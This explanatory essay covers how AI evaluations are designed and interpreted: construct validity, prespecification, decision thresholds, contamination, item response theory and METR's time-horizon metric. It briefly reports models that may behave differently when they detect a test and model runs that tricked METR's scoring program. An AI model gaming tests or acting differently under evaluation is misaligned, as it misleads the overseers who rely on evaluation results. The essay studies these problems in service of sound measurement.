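# The science of AI evaluations: fixing tests in advance, choosing what to measure, and setting thresholds for decisions

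## What is an AI evaluation, and what would it take to make it a science?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an artificial intelligence model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research, an organisation that works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, defined it in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and respond to a written input, the prompt, with text, code or commands to other software. Companies consult evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it, and governments use them to learn what new models make possible. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

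### One evaluation from start to finish

Tests of hacking skill are a convenient example because they are simple to score. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the parts of an evaluation, drawing on the first year of testing at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Evaluators start with a path to harm, such as an attacker using a model to break into critical infrastructure. They identify the ability that would matter on that path and write tasks that require it. The institute often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the model has to find it.

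A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, evaluators add a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to real tools, returns the results and handles errors. They run all of this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the commands from affecting other machines. Evaluators then try different prompts, tools and settings to get the model to perform as well as it can, a process called elicitation. They do this on practice tasks and keep the final tasks separate, because tuning on the final tasks would inflate the score.

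During the run, the model attempts each task several times because the same prompt can lead to different outputs. A program checks whether each attempt found the flag. For open-ended questions, domain experts write a rubric that sets out what a full or partial answer must contain. Usually, a second language model grades the answers against the rubric and human graders check a sample.

Evaluators then have to combine the attempts into one score, and how they do this changes what the score means. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flag on any attempt at any task. Its average success rate is 20 per cent. But if the evaluators allow five attempts and count a task as solved when at least one succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The average is suited to measuring reliability, while the best-of-five score better reflects the position of an attacker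 who can try again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the government institutes of nine countries and the European Union, therefore calls for evaluators to document the scoring rule along with the score.

The last step is to make decisions, and in the AI Security Institute's pilot scheme the first of these is whether to test further. Automated tests take a few days. If they show a worrying jump over earlier models, staff spend one or two weeks on manual work. Further alarming findings lead to full red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous abilities and holes in its safeguards. At this stage the institute may add an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The developer then has to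 judge whether its safeguards are enough.

### Abilities, tendencies and the people who test for them

A hacking test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. A propensity evaluation measures what a model is likely to do, such as how often it deceives a user when nobody has asked it to. Refusals get in the way of a capability test because a model that declines to write an attack may still be able to write one, so the AI Security Institute asks companies for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. For a propensity test, evaluators want the version that users will get, including its refusals, and they want to test it in situations that look like ordinary use.

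That resemblance to ordinary use is hard to achieve. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, recalled the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars switched to a low-pollution mode in laboratory tests but emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at 40 times the level US rules allowed. The laboratory readings were accurate, but regulators could learn almost nothing from them about emissions on the road. Language models may likewise behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

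Developers test their own models, and government institutes also test them. The main ones are the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, in the United States. Both signed agreements with Microsoft in May 2026 to test its most advanced models, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*, a researchers' newsletter (Orallo, Romero, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Outside government, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND, and says such groups lack the resources to keep pace with the leading developers. They also depend on those developers for access. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and what the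 public learns, because they hold the models, data and logs.

### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research published *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* in January 2024, when AI companies had begun to write evaluations into their safety policies. The paper argues roughly that evaluations were becoming the basis for expensive decisions, and that future laws might tie limits on risk to particular tests. A decision not to release a model could cost a company a great deal of money, and the company might challenge that decision in court. The paper therefore argues that evaluations used for such decisions must withstand hostile scrutiny, and that the evaluations available at the time could not.

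If a better prompt can raise a model's score, then a low score may reflect the evaluators' skill as much as the model's limits. The evidence that prompts affect scores came from the models of 2022 and 2023. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in a prompt's format could move the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, saw shifts of about five points from changes as slight as writing the answer options as (1) instead of (A). On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 under one method of prompting and lost to it under another. These figures are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the difficulty of interpreting a low score is more durable.

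Apollo Research used the history of aviation to illustrate how AI evaluation could mature into a science. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures, as aviation pioneers did in the early twentieth century when they were working to make aircraft fly reliably. In a maturing field, researchers, companies and governments agree informally on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo Research placed aviation at this stage from about 1920 to 1950, a period that included the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. A mature field, as aviation became after about 1960, has formal standards backed by statistics, and everyone knows in advance what follows from a given result.

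The comparison with aviation is useful but somewhat too optimistic. An aircraft wing has to hold within a range of temperatures, loads and humidities that engineers can specify, whereas users can type anything into a language model. Engineers also try to show that an aircraft can do something safely, while evaluators of dangerous abilities often try to show that a model cannot do something, whatever prompt or tool a clever user brings to it, which is much harder. Guarantees like those in aviation may only ever be possible for models in narrow, controlled uses.

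Apollo Research called for work on two questions, whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity and how far anyone can trust the result. The first question covers problems such as a test for violent language that catches only the most obvious examples. The second covers coverage of the possible inputs, hidden biases in the procedure and statistical significance. In a mature field, evaluators could say exactly what a test measures and how much of the range of possible inputs it covers. They could repeat the test and get the same result, predict something about future models from the results on current ones, and perhaps state that a bad outcome has a probability below 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

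By that standard, the field in 2026 has entered the maturing stage, at least for the simplest kind of test. In January of that year, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network's guidance called preregistration (a dated record of the test plan, made before the results exist) best practice. However, the guidance covers only automatically graded tests and leaves out propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Apollo Research's greatest concern was how far decisions about risk can rely on capability assessments, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists that question as open.

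### What other sciences have, and what they already had

Apollo Research had argued that evaluations needed to become a science, but said less about what makes something a science. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They described a science as having theories that yield testable hypotheses and instruments that give consistent readings, which also hold outside the laboratory. A science also improves its instruments over time, in their view. They contrasted this with the habit of producing benchmarks while expecting each to be nearly useless within months.

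Weidinger and colleagues take their examples from fields that improved their tests through experience. Early thermometers disagreed until their makers found a reliable liquid, and better thermometers then changed scientists' understanding of temperature. Car safety policy first focused on drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, the focus shifted to the "crashworthiness" of the car, which in Europe later came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. In medicine, reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues infer that testing before release must be combined with monitoring afterwards, and that the findings from monitoring should be used to revise the tests. For example,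 if users keep misunderstanding code that a model writes, a benchmark that checks only whether the code runs should also test whether it is legible.

Apollo Research's essay did not give monitoring after release the same prominence. Its main concern was to make evaluation methods rigorous enough for people to trust the results. Weidinger and colleagues also call for funding. Running HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of specialised processor time for the open ones. The emphasis on constant refinement is compatible with fixing a test in advance, since evaluators can revise a test between rounds as long as they don't change it during one.

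Other researchers doubted that much of this was new. Within weeks of Apollo Research's essay, the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded the initiative and raised the issue of "reinventing the wheel". Burden (2024) made the complaint in more detail in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, arguing that the cognitive sciences have spent more than a century working out how to measure abilities that can't be observed directly, and that AI evaluation had adopted only a fraction of that work. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) traces the contact between the fields to 1964, when Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests.

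One useful method from the older work is item response theory. It comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, and it treats a score as depending on both the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)), which equals one half when ability and difficulty match. If the model fits, an estimate of θ doesn't depend on how many easy items the test contains, as an average score does. CAISI used the method in May 2026 when it judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading US models. That same month, Orallo and colleagues were still complaining about a preprint that set out to "teach" item response theory as a solution, which in their view was "what everybody knows".

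The objection is right about the tools, but Burden makes clear that they cannot be applied to AI unchanged. Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one completes a pattern of symbols, are a good sign of general reasoning in people, but computer programs have beaten most people at them since the 1990s without being able to do much else. Item difficulty is usually estimated from the results of a large and stable population of test-takers, which AI models do not form. Personality questionnaires work even less well. According to a study in the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), by Romero, Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, biases towards one end of the answer scale account for 81 to 90 per cent of the apparent personality of leading models, against 9 to 16 per cent in humans. So evaluators can borrow the methods of the older sciences, but they have to work out again what a score means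 when the test-taker is a machine.

### Three requirements

An evaluation needs three things if a decision is to rest on it. The first is a meaningful outcome variable, which is the quantity the evaluation reports. This variable should have construct validity, meaning that the score is good evidence about what the evaluation is meant to measure. Nobody can judge that until the evaluation defines what it is testing, and *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) finds that evaluations of every type often fail to do so. The second is prespecification, meaning that the evaluators fix the tasks, settings and analysis before they see results. The third is a decision threshold, a result that triggers a stated action. The AI Security Institute has made it a long-term goal to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. The *Twitter thread on AI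 safety evals* advises that people who do not know what action their evaluation should lead to would often do better to work that out first.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model needs stronger safeguards against hacking. It chooses 40 break-in tasks that security professionals regard as realistic, and fixes the scaffold, the prompts and the number of attempts. It also writes down that if the model's average success rate is 50 per cent or more, it will delay the release until the safeguards are ready.

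If the company replaces the tasks with a multiple-choice quiz on security terms, it can follow its plan exactly and the model can score 95 per cent without anyone learning whether the model can break into a computer. If the company keeps the tasks but doesn't fix the plan in advance, its staff may try four scaffolds, get 38, 44, 52 and 57 per cent, and then choose the official result with the launch date in mind. If it keeps both the tasks and the plan but sets no threshold, everybody may accept a score of 52 per cent but disagree about what it means. The security team reads it as a warning, the product team points out that the model failed nearly half the time, and the release goes ahead on schedule.

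## What should an evaluation measure?

A quiz on security terms is an obviously poor measure of hacking skill, but most mismatches between a test and its purpose are harder to spot. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommended reading AI safety evaluations the way a biochemist reads a laboratory paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For example, a Western blot shows how much of a particular protein a sample contains. If treated cells contain less of it than untreated cells, the treatment may have slowed the protein's production or sped up its breakdown. The blot can't distinguish between these explanations, so it isn't enough on its own to support a claim that production slowed.

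AI evaluations leave the same kind of gap. Finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that a model can help someone work out why an experiment failed. A multiple-choice score mixes knowledge with skill at ruling out wrong options. Plenty of people who can't recall the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. Batalis concludes that each such test supports a narrow claim, not that the tests are bad, and that knowing how narrow the claim is helps evaluators decide what to test next.

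### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts that can be checked separately. The phenomenon is the ability or tendency the evaluators want to measure. The task is what the model has to do, the metric is the rule that turns its responses into a number, and the claim is what the evaluators conclude from that number. The paper's main example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer short word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

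An evaluation can go wrong when the phenomenon it measures is poorly defined. "Harmlessness" has no agreed definition, so one team may count a refusal to discuss safe drug doses as harmless while another counts it as a failure, and their scores will not be comparable. Even when the phenomenon is well defined, the task may be unsuitable for measuring it. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from those questions provides little evidence of a model's ability to do arithmetic with larger numbers.

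A metric is flawed when it depends on skills that nobody meant to test. Some benchmarks require answers in a strict computer-readable format, and a model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may get no credit. Finally, the claim made from the results can be broader than the evidence supports. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they say that treating it as a test of general logical reasoning needs more justification.

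### Kinds of validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. No single check can settle whether a test measures such a trait, so they look for several kinds of evidence.

Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon being measured. A hacking evaluation made up only of attacks on flawed websites would lack it, because a real intruder also has to move between machines and avoid detection. An evaluation can also lose content validity when people start using models differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Such a test leaves out most of what matters about a model that works for hours with software tools.

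Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance elsewhere. A coding benchmark has predictive validity if models that score higher on it also complete more of the work a software company gives them. Evidence of this has to come from outside the benchmark, which makes it expensive to collect.

Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with scores from other tests of the same phenomenon. Suppose one test of deception has a model play a salesperson and another asks it to report on its own unfinished work. If the two tests rank models very differently, at least one of them measures something else, or deception is not a single tendency. Discriminant validity means that the scores do not merely follow some other trait. An honesty test that ranks models exactly as a general knowledge test does may be measuring knowledge, since a model that knows more will state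 fewer falsehoods without being more honest.

Agreement between two tests is limited evidence that they measure the intended ability, because they can share a flaw. If both are multiple-choice, for example, skill at ruling out options will raise both scores. Discriminant validity, which requires that a test not correlate strongly with tests of different abilities, is especially hard to establish for language models, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

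### What Bean and colleagues found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers consider these issues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then examined how each paper defined the phenomenon it set out to measure, chose its tasks, scored the responses and justified its conclusions.

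Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. That leaves about 41 per cent of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) with a definition that most researchers would accept. In addition, 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks dealt with a composite phenomenon. The ability to act as an agent, for example, includes recognising what the user wants and producing correctly structured commands. A single score for a composite can stay level while one component improves and another declines.

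Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 per cent, all the items came from datasets that were easily available, and in another 27.0 per cent, some of them did. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For 53.4 per cent, there was some evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers said it did, though even an argument that the design captured users' intentions counted as evidence.

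These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently examined the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many used in release decisions. The review therefore describes academic benchmarks better than it describes the evaluations that governments and companies rely on.

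Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define what they are measuring, state what it excludes and measure its components separately. They should keep other skills out of the score, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format. They should draw items from a defined range of possible tasks, either at random or in proportion to its parts. A small sample drawn this way can be more valid than a large one gathered for convenience. Anyone who reuses a dataset should report what changed and compare results on the old and new versions. The other four recommendations are to prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity in writing.

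Error analysis is perhaps the most underrated of these. If a model fails a reasoning benchmark because it draws bad inferences, the failures are evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning. If it fails because it misreads a table, the benchmark is partly a test of table reading and can be repaired. The GSM8K paper contains no such analysis, but other researchers later sorted the errors into types and used them to guide improvements.

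### When the answers are in the training data

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorised answer, so a correct response no longer shows that it can solve the problem. Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train on huge quantities of internet text, and people post benchmark questions online. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of questions resembling GSM8K, which probably means that contamination had raised the original scores.

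A subtler version of this problem can occur without leaked answers. When developers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit its particular questions. The effect is similar to a student practising on twenty years of past papers without ever seeing the exam itself.

Benchmark authors can keep some questions private or generate new ones by a fixed procedure. They can also add to their files a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find those files and remove them from the training data. A canary string works only if developers look for it, so private questions give stronger protection. But keeping questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to check the test.

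Contamination of a test of dangerous knowledge usually makes the model look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards. Contamination of a test of harmful behaviour is more dangerous because it can make the model look safer than it is. The model may have memorised the right response to the published prompts and still behave badly when a user words the request differently.

### Estimating an ability from many flawed tests

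Because every benchmark has flaws, one approach is to combine many of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care much more about whether a model can do mathematics than about its score on a particular set of problems. Combining many mathematical benchmarks should give a more accurate estimate of that ability than any single benchmark does.

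Psychologists do this with latent factor models. In a simple version, the score of model i on benchmark j is

score_ij = λ_j × ability_i + error_ij

Here the loading, λ_j, measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. Statisticians estimate abilities and loadings together from the correlations between benchmarks. They can then use the loadings to check convergent and discriminant validity, because a good mathematics test should load heavily on mathematical ability and lightly on everything else.

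The method is difficult to use on language models because the main "ability" it extracts is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Models with more parameters do better on nearly every benchmark. Computer scientists have a different approach, the observational scaling law, which compresses benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses these to predict performance on new tasks. This approach doesn't account for measurement error, so a quirk of one benchmark, such as a mistake in its answer key, can distort the estimate of a model's ability.

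Kearns combines the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model. Size affects ability, and ability affects scores, with room for error in the scores. Reduced to a single ability, the idea is

ability_i = a + b × log(size_i) + u_i
score_ij = λ_j × ability_i + error_ij

where u_i is the part of a model's ability that its size doesn't account for. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and a large model gets no credit for mathematics merely because it is large. Kearns fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. It fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

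This is good evidence that separating size from ability helps, but it is less useful for judging the leading commercial models, because their developers mostly keep parameter counts secret. Kearns justifies pooling by the law of large numbers, by which errors shrink as measurements accumulate, but that works only if the errors are independent. If many mathematics benchmarks draw on the same leaked questions, combining them will give a precise estimate of something other than mathematical ability.

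### Averages, worst cases and consistency

Even with a valid set of tasks, evaluators have to choose which feature of the results to report. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, shows how much can depend on this choice. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in families of four close variants.

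The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required a model to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The gap between the two scores was far larger for weaker models. The twelve models that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail looked nearly identical on a lenient measure that counted success on any of several tries, with scores between 98.5 and 100 per cent, but their scores on the strict measure ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent.

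Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right with probability p on each try and its errors are independent, it is right on all of k tries with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.97, that is about 89 per cent over four tries and 54 per cent over twenty. But errors need not be independent. A model that always fails the same 3 per cent of questions, and never fails the others, scores 97 per cent on both measures. The consistency score therefore helps show whether failures are scattered or confined to particular questions, which the average cannot show. Confined failures are easier for users to work around, because they can learn what to avoid.

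These scores also depend on how the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the results probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, used a stricter filter, so a low score on it partly reflects how the questions were chosen. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, which explains why the first results looked so different from those on other popular tests.

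For safety, even a consistency score may not be strict enough. A model that gives good advice to 9,999 people and helps the next one to poison someone would still have a high average score. For evaluators of safeguards, worst-case behaviour, the most harmful response that anybody can get from the model, is more relevant. But they can only report the worst response they have found, and a longer search may turn up a worse one, so a worst-case result means little without a description of how hard they looked.

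Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It recommends considering whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. The cases range from a user who asks for instructions for self-harm to one who innocently asks about a drug dose and could be hurt by a wrong answer. The guidance also concedes that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

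One way to combine frequency and severity is to give each harmful response a weight and divide the total by the number of requests. Suppose two models each handle 1,000 requests, and a mildly harmful answer has a weight of 1. Model A gives 20 mildly harmful answers. Model B gives five mildly harmful answers and one severely harmful answer. By a simple count, B is much safer, with harm in 0.6 per cent of cases against 2 per cent for A. If a severely harmful answer has a weight of 100, B's total is 105 against A's 20, and A is safer. The ranking changes when that weight passes 15. Evaluators have to judge, rather than measure, how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm, and they should do so before they know which model the weight favours.

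An evaluation that measures harmful answers should also measure needless refusals, because a model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a research grant programme, recommends counting both and reporting results by level of severity. It also suggests scoring each aspect of a response as a separate pass or fail, and checking AI graders against human experts. As a rough guide, it proposes at least 1,000 distinct items for simple, single-exchange evaluations and at least 100 for complex conversations. Those sizes are better suited to detecting common failures than rare ones. If one request in 10,000 leads to disaster, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem.

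### Scores give an order but not a distance

Suppose three successive models score 50, 70 and 90 per cent on a valid benchmark. Both gains are 20 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which item response theory uses, the scores become 0, 0.85 and 2.20, so the second gain is about 1.6 times the first. Measured by failures, the first step removes 40 per cent of them and the second removes two thirds of the rest. All of these scales rank the models in the same order, and the test results alone don't show which scale tracks ability.

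*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure of AI progress can show that progress is speeding up. That would require an interval scale, on which equal differences always stand for equal amounts, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Benchmarks don't provide one. A student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but that doesn't mean the first student is 50 per cent better.

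More elaborate statistics don't remove the difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve. The distances between models depend on the shape of that curve, which the statistician chooses. New benchmarks add a further complication, since their authors aim them at whatever current models can nearly do. Lewis suspects that part of an apparent acceleration in 2024 came from a wave of reasoning benchmarks that separated the newer models more sharply, though he admits that the evidence is far from conclusive.

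The argument is convincing about "capability" in general, but it has less force when the measure is itself what people care about. If an insurer wants to know what share of its claims a model processes correctly, an improvement from 70 to 90 per cent covers as many additional claims as one from 50 to 70. That is a reason to prefer outcome variables in units that matter outside the test. The time horizon, which measures the length of tasks in human working time, is one attempt to find such a unit.

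An ordering is also enough for some decisions. A company that has promised stronger safeguards above a certain score only needs to know whether its model exceeds that score. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models also depends little on the scale, because it compares the dates at which models reached similar levels. Forecasts of when a model will reach some future level depend on the scale much more, because they extend a trend whose shape changes with it.

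### Surrogate endpoints

Deaths and strokes may take years to appear, so medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that they expect to stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for the risk of stroke because, in trials of many drugs, those that lowered blood pressure generally prevented strokes too.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to be a poor surrogate for the risk of death. Patients who had them were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether this saved lives. Patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, died at more than twice the rate of patients who took a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but this did not reduce deaths, even though the heartbeats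 and death were correlated.

Benchmark scores carry the same risk. Models with low scores on a test of harmful behaviour may cause less harm, as long as nobody has trained them on that test. Once developers use the score as a target, they may lower it without reducing the harm. Batalis gives the related example of a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish but fails in an animal because it can't reach the tumour, poisons healthy tissue or breaks down too soon. Similarly, a model's correct answer may have no effect on the world if the user misunderstands it, lacks the equipment or carries out the steps badly.

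Surrogate measures are harder to validate in AI than in medicine. Medical researchers validate a surrogate by running trials that also record the final outcome. For biological attacks, there are almost no outcomes to compare with the scores. AI models also change faster than human bodies do, so a relation between scores and harm that held for last year's models may not hold for this year's. Validation is more realistic for frequent harms, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, because monitoring after release can show whether better scores were followed by fewer break-ins or injuries.

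### Three ways to measure help with causing harm

"The model helps a novice cause harm" is a typical concern in safety policies, but it is too vague to test. Suppose the worry is that someone without biology training could use a model to produce a dangerous virus. Evaluators could turn that worry into at least three outcome variables.

A knowledge score would be the share of open-ended, expert-written questions about growing and handling viruses that a version of the model without refusals answers correctly. Evaluators can run this test cheaply on every new model. But it would not show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice when the model is wrong, and may ruin the experiment even with perfect instructions. The score would also not reflect the protection that refusals give in the released product.

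Evaluators could measure a severity-weighted rate of harmful assistance by sending the released model a varied set of dangerous requests and having experts grade how much usable help each response gives. This measure accounts for refusals, but it doesn't show whether the help adds anything to what a novice could find with a search engine. It also misses users who split a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions, unless the evaluators include such conversations.

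Uplift would be the difference in success rates between novices who have the model and novices who have only the internet, on a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. This measure comes closest to the original worry because it includes the effects of users' confusion and clumsiness. It would miss the later steps of an attack, such as producing the virus in quantity and spreading it, as well as unusually talented or determined people, who may gain much more than the average volunteer. And since the task is harmless, the model is unlikely to refuse, so the result doesn't test the safeguards.

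Suppose a new model answers 80 per cent of the knowledge questions, has a harmful-assistance rate close to zero, and gives an uplift of 10 points. These results are compatible. The model has the knowledge, refuses direct requests for dangerous help, and helps novices do somewhat better when it doesn't refuse. Whether it is safe to release depends largely on how easily someone can get around the refusals, which none of the three variables measures.

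## How well does one widely used outcome variable, the time horizon, hold up?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express what models can do in a unit people already understand. Despite their extensive knowledge, the leading models at the time could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this was because models often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. If so, the length of a task should predict whether a model completes it, and on METR's tasks it did.

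A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means that a model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the tasks. The model usually works several times faster than the expert, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has been unusually influential, though its curve is fitted to only 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped win support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

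### Timing people and running models

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest only require looking up a fact, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts.

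The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Times of one, two and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of 2.3 hours. METR could not get valid timings for 29 per cent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

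To test a model, METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold. METR then runs the model six times on each main task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. A larger limit can raise the score. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success as

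p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by β.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and β is 0.6. A success rate of 80 per cent corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, the number of times ten hours must be halved to reach the model's 80 per cent horizon, which is about two hours. Its 99 per cent horizon would be about three minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

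A model can consistently succeed at some tasks about as long as its 50 per cent horizon and consistently fail at others. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. It found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83 per cent of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome, whereas a curve that treats the runs as independent predicts about 60 per cent. Much of a task's difficulty for a particular model therefore depends on something other than its length, and six runs at one task are much less informative than single runs at six different tasks.

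### Changing the tasks changed the trend

The data from March 2025 showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The doubling time depended on the suite and also on where the trend line started:

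| Trend line starts in | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this had a smaller effect.

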